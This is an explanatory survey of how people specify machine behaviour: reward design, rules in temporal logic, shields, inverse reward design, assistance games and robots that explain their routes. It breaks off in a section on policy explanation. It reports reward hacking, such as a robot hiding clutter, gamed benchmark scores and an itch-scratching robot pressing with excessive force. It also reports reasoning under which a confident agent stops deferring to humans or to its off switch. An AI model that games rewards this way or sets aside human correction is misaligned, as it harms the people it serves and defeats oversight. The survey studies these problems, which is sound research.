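# Human-in-the-loop specification: questioning a learned policy and giving it rules

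## Policies, rewards and rules: the background

In human-in-the-loop specification, people shape a machine's behaviour by questioning it about how it acts and giving it rules that it must follow from then on. A specification here is anything that determines what a machine should and should not do, such as a formula, a set of examples or a page of rules in ordinary language. In fixed reward design, which is older and still common, engineers write a formula that scores behaviour, train the machine to score highly, and consult nobody about the formula afterwards. If the formula leaves out something that people care about, the people who notice are often not the ones who wrote it. Questions and corrections let those people influence the machine's behaviour, and researchers have tried the approach on robots, driving and language models.

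### States, actions and rewards

Much of this research describes the machine's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making decisions step by step when outcomes are uncertain. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, give a common form, $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states the machine can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions it can take. The transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

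For example, a delivery robot might move around a floor divided into squares. Its state is the square it stands on, and its actions are moves to the four neighbouring squares. The transition function might give a move a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and a 10 per cent chance that the wheels slip and the robot stays put. The simplest reward that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe for such grids is −1 for each time step and 1 for reaching the goal. Without slips or discounting, a four-step route totals −3 and a six-step route totals −5, so a robot that maximises the total takes the shorter route.

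A policy, written $\pi$, is a mapping from states to actions; here, it gives the move the robot makes on every square. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define it a little more generally, as a mapping from each state to probabilities over actions. One complete run of states and actions is a trajectory. In reinforcement learning, the machine searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R\right]$.

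On a small grid, the policy is a table of arrows that anybody could read. Larger problems have far too many states for a table, so engineers store the policy in a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, which training adjusts when the network makes mistakes. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, such models learn from data rather than hand-written instructions, so an engineer cannot look up a line that reads "avoid wet floors". Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz observe in *Explaining in Time* that explanation of these opaque systems has drifted towards mere "interpretation", which approximates what happened inside them to varying degrees.

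Even the table of arrows shows only what the robot does, and a reader has to guess why. An arrow that leads round a wet square looks the same whether the robot is avoiding a penalty or the dry way happened to be shorter. More generally, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) point out in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* that policies learned from reward contain no explicit principles about what is allowed.

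### Queries and assertions

A query is a question a person asks to find out what a policy does or would do, or why. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) separate factual questions about the machine's rules, actions and rule violations from "why" questions. Their system answers a "why" question by comparing the trajectory it followed with counterfactual ones it could have followed. The word can also refer to a question put to the person. In one procedure that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call a query, the algorithm presents a set of options and the person picks the best.

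An assertion is a person's statement of a rule that the machine should follow from then on, such as "you must not enter the wet square". It lasts longer than a command like "turn left", which covers one action. It is also more exact than the plus and minus buttons people often use to train learning machines, because the person states in words what the machine should do or avoid. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that button feedback always comes late and may refer to one state or to a whole sequence of them, so the algorithm has to work out what the person disliked.

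Many assertions express norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough people in a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. This demand separates norms from habits and tastes. Many people take milk in their coffee without requiring it of anyone else, but customers at a coffee counter expect one another to queue. Norms apply in far fewer situations than values such as fairness or dignity. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one ought to do in everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms they collected were specific to the scene.

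Questioning a policy and giving it rules form a loop. Someone asks the delivery robot why it arrived with wet wheels, learns that the shortest route crosses a freshly mopped square, and tells it to keep off that square. Then she asks which way it would go now. This second question checks that the rule took effect and shows how it changed the rest of the robot's behaviour. If the new route runs through a room where someone is asleep, she needs to add another rule and ask again. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) combines questions and rules in one conversation with a shopping robot.

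### "Always" and "eventually"

That robot, like several other systems, stores its rules in temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A formula is true or false of a whole trajectory. The operator G ("globally") means "always", so $\mathbf{G}\,p$ holds if $p$ is true at every step. F means "eventually", so $\mathbf{F}\,p$ holds if $p$ is true now or at some later step. The rule about the mopped floor becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg \textit{wet}$, where $\neg$ stands for "not", and the robot's errand becomes $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered}$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) combines operators in the example $\mathbf{G}(r \vee \mathbf{X}g)$, where X means "at the next step". This formula holds if, at every step, $r is true or $g$ is true one step later.

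A safety specification is a rule whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues describe these as rules that "something bad should never happen". $\mathbf{G}\,\neg \textit{wet}$ is a safety specification because one step onto the wet square breaks it permanently, whereas $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered}$ is not, because the parcel may still arrive as long as the trip continues. Safety specifications can be more elaborate than a plain ban, such as a rule that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds.

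### Four places for a rule

Engineers can put the rule about the wet square into the reward, as a penalty. Suppose that the four-step route crosses the square and a dry detour takes six steps. With a penalty of 1, the robot still takes the wet route, because its total of −4 beats the detour's −5. A penalty of 3 lowers the wet route's total to −6, and the robot takes the detour. But if a trolley then blocks the corridor and lengthens the dry route to ten steps, its total falls to −9 and the robot crosses the wet square again. Changing the penalty also means training again. *Follow the STARs* (2025) makes this complaint about all methods that build the specification into the policy, noting that engineers must produce a new policy whenever objectives, surroundings or rewards change. Human feedback on the reward does not easily solve these problems because, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement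 Learning* (2022), people find it hard to convey constraints that are conditional or seldom come up.

In a planner, a program that works out a course of action in advance from a model of the world, a rule can remain a separate item with a rank. Kasenberg and Scheutz demonstrated this with a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot and four norms. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not talking to people while they speak had 5, avoiding damage to itself had 200, and not letting humans come to injury had 40,000. The planner first looks for the policy most likely to obey all the norms. When norms clash, that probability can be zero for every policy, so it can't be used to choose between them. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend a norm for a step, with a penalty proportional to the norm's weight. Discounting aside, suspending the injury norm for one step carries the same penalty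 as suspending the cleaning norm for 40,000 steps.

Someone still has to turn the sentence into a formula. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. Several sensible rules may conflict when translated too rigidly, leaving the planner with no solution. The translation may also omit something the speaker took for granted, so that the plan satisfies the formula but doesn't do what the speaker intended.

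A rule for a language model can stay a sentence, placed in the text the model reads. How the model responds to it depends on training. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large amount of text, which gives it broad information but no particular way of behaving. In post-training, they refine it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs people prefer and penalising the others. For mathematics and computer code, they can reward correctness instead. In the terms of decision processes, the text so far is the state, the next fragment of text is the action, and the trained network is the policy.

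Instructions to a language model come from several parties. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes written rules called the Model Spec. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A "chain of command" determines which instruction applies when instructions conflict. Written rules can shape a model during training or be included in its input when it is used. Anyone who can type can quickly add a rule to the input, but how the rule affects behaviour depends on the learned policy. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for models that exercise judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Such judgment is useful, but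 it means that nobody can predict the model's conduct from the rules alone.

A runtime check is a program, separate from the policy, that tests each proposed action against the rules before the machine carries it out. Alshiekh and colleagues call theirs a shield, and they compute it in advance from a safety specification and a coarse model of the surroundings. It can act before the learner chooses, by supplying a list of safe actions at every step, or afterwards, by replacing the chosen action only if it is unsafe. Testing only the next step is not enough, because a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. The shield must therefore rule out every state from which the car can no longer avoid going over. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game in which the environment moves and the system replies. The shield permits only replies after which the system can stay safe whatever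 the environment does next. It works without anyone having to understand the policy. Products built on language models use filters that are loosely similar to shields, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as detecting and blocking harmful inputs or outputs.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a rule that the machine may never break, whatever the gain. A soft constraint is a rule that the machine is penalized for breaking, but a large enough gain outweighs the penalty. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) places a probabilistic level between the two, where the machine follows the rule with a stated probability.

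The penalty for the wet square is soft by construction, and the vacuum robot's norms are formally soft too, though hardly anything in its small world outweighs 40,000. A shield is hard only as far as its model of the surroundings is right. Kim and colleagues stress that formal guarantees lapse outside their stated assumptions, and a shield whose model omits a leaking pipe will let the robot roll into the puddle. A rule written as a sentence in a language model's text is neither soft nor hard in these senses, because it has no set penalty and no barrier to enforce it. Only testing can show how reliably the model follows it.

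Hard constraints are not always better than soft ones. The open problems that Kushwaha and Biron list for hard safety filters include infeasibility, where the rules leave no permitted action, and deadlock, where the machine gets stuck. Soft methods can also work without a model of the surroundings, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes as their main advantage. People's norms also vary in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" on the scale that Malle and colleagues use, so a person who tells a robot "don't" has not yet said whether she means a hard or a soft constraint.

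### Three questions for every case

The machine's answers need to be true, because a person who believes a false explanation will write a rule against a fault that does not exist or overlook one that does. Arnold and colleagues argue that a social robot's explanations must accurately represent how it came to act, what purpose the action served and which norms the robot recognised. An accurate explanation has to match what the machine goes on to do, and fluency is no evidence that it will.

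Human-in-the-loop specification relies on people being able to state what they value, since someone has to recognise a fault and put the remedy into words. If most norms apply only in particular settings, a rule that fits the corridor may be wrong for the kitchen, and the person who wrote it may not find out until the robot enters the kitchen. Some people may also have no settled view before they are asked, in which case their answer depends partly on how the question is worded.

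A stated rule binds a robot only if it changes the robot's behaviour, continues to do so after the conversation has moved on, and holds even when breaking it would be advantageous. If the robot replies "okay", that shows at most that it has registered the sentence. Staying off the wet square when the dry route is shorter doesn't show that the rule binds, because the robot would have no reason to cross the square anyway. A useful test is whether it still stays off when the trolley is in the corridor and the wet route would save six steps.

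## Writing the reward in advance

Under fixed reward design, the people who later share a corridor with the machine have no say in the reward it maximises. The failures of this approach are well known, but any method that consults people has to do better than fixed reward design, which is hard on some tasks.

### The case for a fixed reward

Anyone can read a written reward formula, dispute a term and run the training again, and the formula gives the same trajectory the same score every time. Human judges get tired and bored, and two of them may disagree about the same run. Training also often involves far more trials than anyone could watch.

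These advantages matter most where a program can check the result, as in Go, whose rules determine who has won. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount the best-known game of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37, AlphaGo played a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some Go players assumed the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. A teacher scoring each move would probably have marked it down. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned by playing against itself for 40 days, rediscovered the corner patterns that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study. Dharna and colleagues' examples outside games include running data centres and controlling plasma in fusion reactors.

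The same kind of search also finds loopholes. If a household robot's reward depends on how little clutter is visible, it can score well by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cupboards. This problem is called reward misspecification. The designer has a true reward $R^*$ in mind, but the machine maximises a written substitute, or proxy, $\hat{R}$. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) writes the gap between them as $\Delta(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) - R^*(s,a)$ and defines reward hacking as cases where the proxy far exceeds the true reward. It proposes weakening learning wherever the gap is likely to be large. There is hardly any gap in Go, because winning is the whole aim, but no rulebook settles what counts as success in a hospital corridor.

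### Putting a price on the ward

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot earns 10 points a parcel. It can deliver 4 parcels an hour by crossing a ward where patients are asleep, or 3 by going round. It crosses, because that earns 40 points an hour instead of 30. After complaints, an engineer adds a penalty of 5 points for each hour of crossing. The robot still crosses, because it still earns 35. The engineer raises the penalty to 15, which reduces the reward for crossing to 25, and the robot goes round. Months later, the hospital decides that deliveries are too slow, doubles the reward to 20 points a parcel and retrains the robot. Crossing now earns $80 - 15 = 65$ points an hour and going round earns 60, so the robot crosses the ward again.

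If each parcel is worth $v$ points and the penalty is $p$ points an hour, the robot crosses the ward whenever $4v - p > 3v$, that is, whenever $v > p$. The penalty therefore keeps the robot out only while it exceeds the value of one extra parcel. Someone who doubled the value of parcels would have had no particular reason to consider the effect on the ward.

Pan and colleagues call this kind of error misweighting, where the reward counts the right things in the wrong proportions. Their taxonomy, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts as background, also includes ontological and scope errors. In an ontological error, the reward measures one thing in place of another, as if the hospital penalised wheel noise when it cares about how many patients wake. In a scope error, the reward measures the right thing over too small a region or too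 short a time, for instance by counting noise inside the ward but not at its open door.

One way to avoid setting a price is to rank the rules, so that no number of parcels can outweigh a broken one. Another is to state how often the robot may break a rule and let training find the penalty. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, do this for a method that developers commonly use to fine-tune language models. Each rule $k$ has a permitted rate of violation $d_k$ and a penalty weight, or multiplier, $\lambda_k$. In the standard form of the idea, training repeatedly applies

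$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k} - d_k)\big),$$

where $J_{C_k}$ is the measured rate of violation and $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the rule too often and falls once it complies. On the ward it would climb to around 10 while parcels earn 10, and to around 20 if the hospital doubled their value and trained again.

Girgis and colleagues tried this on a ten-by-ten grid where a fifth of the squares were lava and the agent had to keep its battery charged, with a limit of 1 per cent on each kind of violation. If the algorithm adds up the reward and penalties and then rescales the total, raising one multiplier also changes the influence of the other rules. Rescaling each part before adding made learning steadier, and the method also kept to its limits better in driving and mathematics tasks. But because the limit permits some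 violations, a robot that keeps within 1 per cent will still wake some patients. Someone also has to identify the ward as a problem beforehand.

### Experts at work

A textbook by Sutton and Barto advises designers to reward what they want achieved and let the machine work out how. Few follow the advice, because a reward that arrives only on success can be too rare to learn from. Designers instead add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight publications whose authors described their process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reported that 92 per cent of 24 surveyed practitioners had designed their latest reward the same way.

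Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people write a reward. Each had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research; 17 were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. They had an hour and were paid $40, plus another $10 if their agent ranked among the ten best. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

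When food and water lay in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the final rewards people wrote led to the right optimal policy, compared with 47 per cent when they lay in opposite corners. The other 53 per cent in the opposite-corner case failed to encode the task, even though the grid had at most 36 squares.

One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, and gave that state a reward of 1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, thirsty but not hungry −0.35, and both at once −1. This ranks the states sensibly, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time, and an agent that stands at the water drinking collects 0.3 at every step with little risk. If it walks to the food, thirst returns after ten steps on average, and it may have to walk back hungry and thirsty at −1 a step. The optimal policy under this reward is therefore to drink for ever. 83 per cent of participants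 judged states one at a time like this, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. One participant noticed the problem, saying that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", but still submitted a reward that gave that state 0.5.

Trial and error also produced rewards that suited one learning algorithm and failed with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better under at least one standard algorithm. Separately, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did when trained on them, then changed only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The study covers a single toy task under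 time pressure, and professionals with weeks to work would presumably do better. But they would also work on problems with far more than four numbers, usually without a known correct answer to compare against.

Language models now do much of this trial and error. A model writes several reward functions as code, an algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best function based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods and found that only four of the 30 design choices it tested clearly helped. These systems typically write rewards that score far higher on benchmarks than human-written ones. However, a benchmark score generally comes from another written reward, which can be faulty too. On simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward for walking or crawling,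 but raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well. Another robot, which scored highly at scratching a patient's itch, at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The only raters were two of the researchers, but a larger panel isn't needed to reject that scratch. Their ratings also show how hard it is to judge care tasks by watching. Their judgments of whether the robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 for simple manipulation but only 0.36 for care tasks, where much depends on forces that a video does not show. A faulty reward can also make a machine harder to question. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), language models trained on a faulty reward produce written reasoning that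 is less useful for monitoring them.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers designers a more direct check, a metric that compares how a reward ranks behaviours with how a stakeholder ranks them. It warns that the metric's result may mislead if the stakeholder's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.

### Behaviour that no reward can single out

Some difficulties would remain even with better designers. Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. They considered three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking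 of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. To put it in the hospital, suppose the robot visits two wards in turn and parks on the left or the right in each. The staff want one ward to have left-hand parking and the other right-hand parking, and do not mind which is which. Let the rewards be $a_L$ and $a_R$ in the first ward and $b_L$ and $b_R$ in the second. The acceptable policies earn $a_L + b_R$ and $a_R + b_L$, and the unacceptable ones earn $a_L + b_L$ and $a_R + b_R$. But

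$$(a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L) = (a_L + b_L) + (a_R + b_R).$$

If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, both unacceptable ones must earn it too. Requiring only that each acceptable policy earn more than each unacceptable one does not help, because the acceptable pair would then have a higher total than the unacceptable pair, and the two totals must be equal. The same argument holds with discounting, which only changes the sizes of the numbers.

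The designer can get around this by adding the first parking choice to the state, so that the reward in the second ward can depend on it. But the designer then has to know which parts of the past matter, because a reward that depends on the whole history quickly becomes too large to learn from. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a fully described environment and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In almost every condition they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and more were inexpressible when the acceptable policies differed widely from one another. Another theorem is perhaps more troubling in practice, because it shows that a task may be expressible in each of several environments separately and yet have no single reward that works in all of them.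 The designer therefore needs to know where the machine will operate.

A large enough penalty does express "keep out" for the hospital robot. The engineer's trouble was choosing and maintaining the number, which the theorem doesn't explain. The theorem matters for demands about patterns of conduct, such as consistency or taking turns. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the machine could do as well as what it does. For example, a rule that the robot must always be able to get back to its charger is modal.

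### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design keeps the written formula but stops treating it as the last word. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that a designer tests a reward in particular surroundings. The formula is good evidence of what she wants there and weak evidence about anything she never tested. They model her choice as

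$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\big]\Big).$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a trajectory $\xi$, such as parcels delivered and hours spent crossing the ward. The vector $\tilde{w}$ holds the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the weights she really means, and $\tilde{M}$ is the environment she had in mind. The expectation measures how good the robot's behaviour under the written weights would be by her true standard. The number $\beta$ expresses how competent a designer she is. The formula makes her more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in $\tilde{M}$. Bayes' rule then turns it round, giving the probability of each possible true reward:

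$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M})\,P(w^*).$$

In the ward example, this changes what a penalty of 15 means. When the engineer chose it, parcels earned 10 and the robot went round, and it would have done the same with a penalty of 50 or 500. Any of the three could therefore plausibly be what the engineer intended. A true penalty of 2 is less plausible, because the robot should then have been crossing all along. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the trajectory that does best under the worst plausible reward, $\arg\max_\xi \min_w w^\top \phi(\xi)$. When parcels rise to 20, crossing would earn only 30 points under a true penalty of 50, while going round would earn 60, so the robot still goes round.

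"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on grid maps where the designer wanted a robot to reach a target and keep off grass, but had forgotten that lava might exist. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three familiar types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the inference was harder when the behaviour it worked from had been planned on terrain the classifier had already sorted.

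The researchers drew the written rewards at random in the simpler tests and picked them themselves in the harder ones. In the later study by Booth and colleagues, other people wrote the rewards, so it is a useful check on the assumptions. It supports the central one, since many experts wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones. But five of the 30 participants submitted rewards that were wrong even in the easiest layout, and a robot that trusted those rewards there would have learned the wrong lesson. The mistakes also had a common cause, the habit of scoring states one at a time, whereas the model treats a designer's errors as random noise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the worst case also has a drawback, because the robot avoids a giant pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be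 the key next step.

Later work went in that direction. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the machine proposes test environments likely to expose faults in the current reward. One was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy but made the simulated vehicle crash. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) uses queries to recover goals that users leave unstated because their model of the task differs from the machine's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead trains a policy to be cautious in advance, by preparing it for a set of possible rewards that correlate with the written one. Girgis and colleagues consider inverse reward design most useful in changing surroundings and prefer explicit limits in stable ones.

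### Assistance games

An assistance game goes further and leaves the machine uncertain about its reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines one version, in which a human H and a robot R act in the same world and both receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The parameter $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. The human knows its value, but the robot has only a probability distribution over the possible values. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from learning about $\theta$ and the human benefits from teaching the robot. The robot does not copy the human's desires, so if it learns that someone wants coffee, it should fetch coffee for that person rather than start wanting coffee itself.

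An example with office supplies shows why teaching differs from ordinary behaviour. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human with $\theta = 0.49$ very slightly prefers staples. Left alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the robot sees two staples and infers that she prefers them, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each and the robot infers that she has no strong preference, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Standard methods for inferring a reward from behaviour cannot account for her choice, because they assume that people act as if nobody were learning from them.

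*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what the robot should infer from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) therefore measures the pair's regret (how far the human and assistant together fall short) over repeated rounds in which preferences may change.

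Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose the delivery robot, which earns 10 points per parcel, assigns equal probability to crossing the ward doing no harm and to it doing harm worth 30 points an hour. Crossing has an expected value of $40 - 15 = 25$, so the robot goes round for 30. If it asks a nurse first, half the time it learns that it may cross and earns 40, and otherwise it goes round and earns 30, for an average of 35. The question is worth asking if it causes the nurse less than 5 points' worth of trouble.

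*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to assistants built on language models. The system drafts several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In household planning tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, against 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. A language model played the users in these tests, and real people may answer less helpfully.

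For years, a practical objection to assistance games was that researchers could solve only tiny ones, with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, where there were more than $10^{400}$ possible houses and only the human knew the plan. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next actions, and a search algorithm uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated builder, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They especially liked how it responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed other wrong ones itself.

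The assistant could learn from a broken block because Laidlaw and colleagues had given it a good model of how people build. Models that assumed near-optimal players predicted real players badly, and the best model combined planning with recordings of five people. Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating chat messages as moves in the same kind of game, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task is done. How such an assistant interpreted a correction would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled the real one.

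This also affects whether a stated rule binds the machine. In an assistance game, "keep out of the ward" is evidence about $\theta$, and so is an order to stop. The machine weighs both with everything else it has observed. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains, a robot that is unsure what a person wants can have good reason to leave its off switch working, because her decision to use it is evidence of what she wants. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain or starts to think she is unreliable. In the games that *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) analyses, an agent never prefers to consult a human it thinks is more likely than not to give the wrong instruction. A rule that should hold even when the machine is confident that the speaker is mistaken therefore needs some other support.

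The formal game also begins with a human who already knows $\theta$. A night nurse may be certain that the robot should not wake her patients but not know how many delayed parcels a night's sleep is worth. If she has never formed that number, the robot cannot recover it by observing her behaviour or asking her a question, though a conversation might help her work one out.

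## Asking a robot when, what and why it acts

In 2016 Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted any passer-by to be able to question a robot in ordinary language. She thought people would trust such machines more if they could "dialogue, query, and correct" them (Marquart, *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions*, 2016). Her team's CoBots, wheeled robots that carried things and guided visitors around several floors of offices, had driven themselves more than 1,000 kilometres, mostly out of sight. When one arrived at an office door, nobody could tell by looking at it which route it had taken or why it was late.

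### Choosing the level of detail

The robots kept logs of coordinates and motor speeds. A programmer looking for a bug may want all of that, but a visitor may want one sentence. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) therefore gives the listener three settings. Abstraction has four levels, from map coordinates up to the names of rooms and corridors. Locality determines whether the account covers the whole route, one region such as a floor, or the area around a single landmark. Specificity determines whether it is a general picture, a summary or a detailed narrative. Together the settings allow 36 accounts of the same trip.

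At one setting, the robot described a trip from office 3201 to office 7416 in seven clauses that named each corridor, the elevator, a bridge and a kitchen. At another, it reported only that it had travelled 56.18 metres on the seventh floor in 75 seconds. On 24 routes, detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the level of abstraction, and general pictures averaged 10 to 18. These counts show that the settings work, but they don't measure whether anyone found the accounts useful.

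The team also had to interpret ordinary requests, because people do not ask for "abstraction level 4". *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) includes an experiment in which 100 people wrote 2,400 requests online, such as "How did you get here?" A program learned to identify which setting each request concerned and whether to raise or lower it, and got 73 per cent right. It did worse when seven people talked to a CoBot, choosing the intended change in 46 of 84 exchanges, though a listener who gets the wrong account can ask again.

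Most of these accounts were descriptions rather than explanations. Selvaraj (2017), in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, gives an example of the difference: "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, and adding that it was the shortest path makes it an explanation. Selvaraj also points out that someone has to connect the robot's data to words, for instance by marking every kitchen on the map, and that doing this by hand becomes impractical in large or changing buildings. Selvaraj automated one small part of this with a neural network that recognised from a camera image which floor the robot had reached.

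Correcting the robot was still future work. Veloso's example was a person telling the robot to come the other way next time, but that person would first need to know what the robot usually does, which she could not learn from an account of one trip.

### From a log to a sentence

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers three kinds of question about a robot's policy: "When do you do X?", "What do you do when Y?" and "Why didn't you do X?" The controller can be a set of hand-written if-then rules, a table learned by trial and error, or a deep neural network. The system treats them all alike because it works from a record of what the controller does, without interpreting its internals.

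A programmer first marks the functions in the robot's existing code that count as actions and the variables that describe the situation. While the robot runs, the system logs each call to a marked function and the variables' values at that moment. It then builds two models from the log. The environment model records what tends to follow each action, and the behaviour model records what the controller does in each state. The behaviour model is an estimate, $\hat\pi$, of the true policy $\pi$, and all of the robot's answers are about this estimate.

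The programmer also supplies a vocabulary of predicates. Each predicate is a yes-or-no test on the state with a phrase attached, such as "the floor is wet". When a question arrives, the system matches it to one of the templates and fills the blank with an action or with predicates. For "When do you do X?", it collects the states where the model predicts X:

$$S_X = \{\, s : \hat\pi(s) = X \,\}.$$

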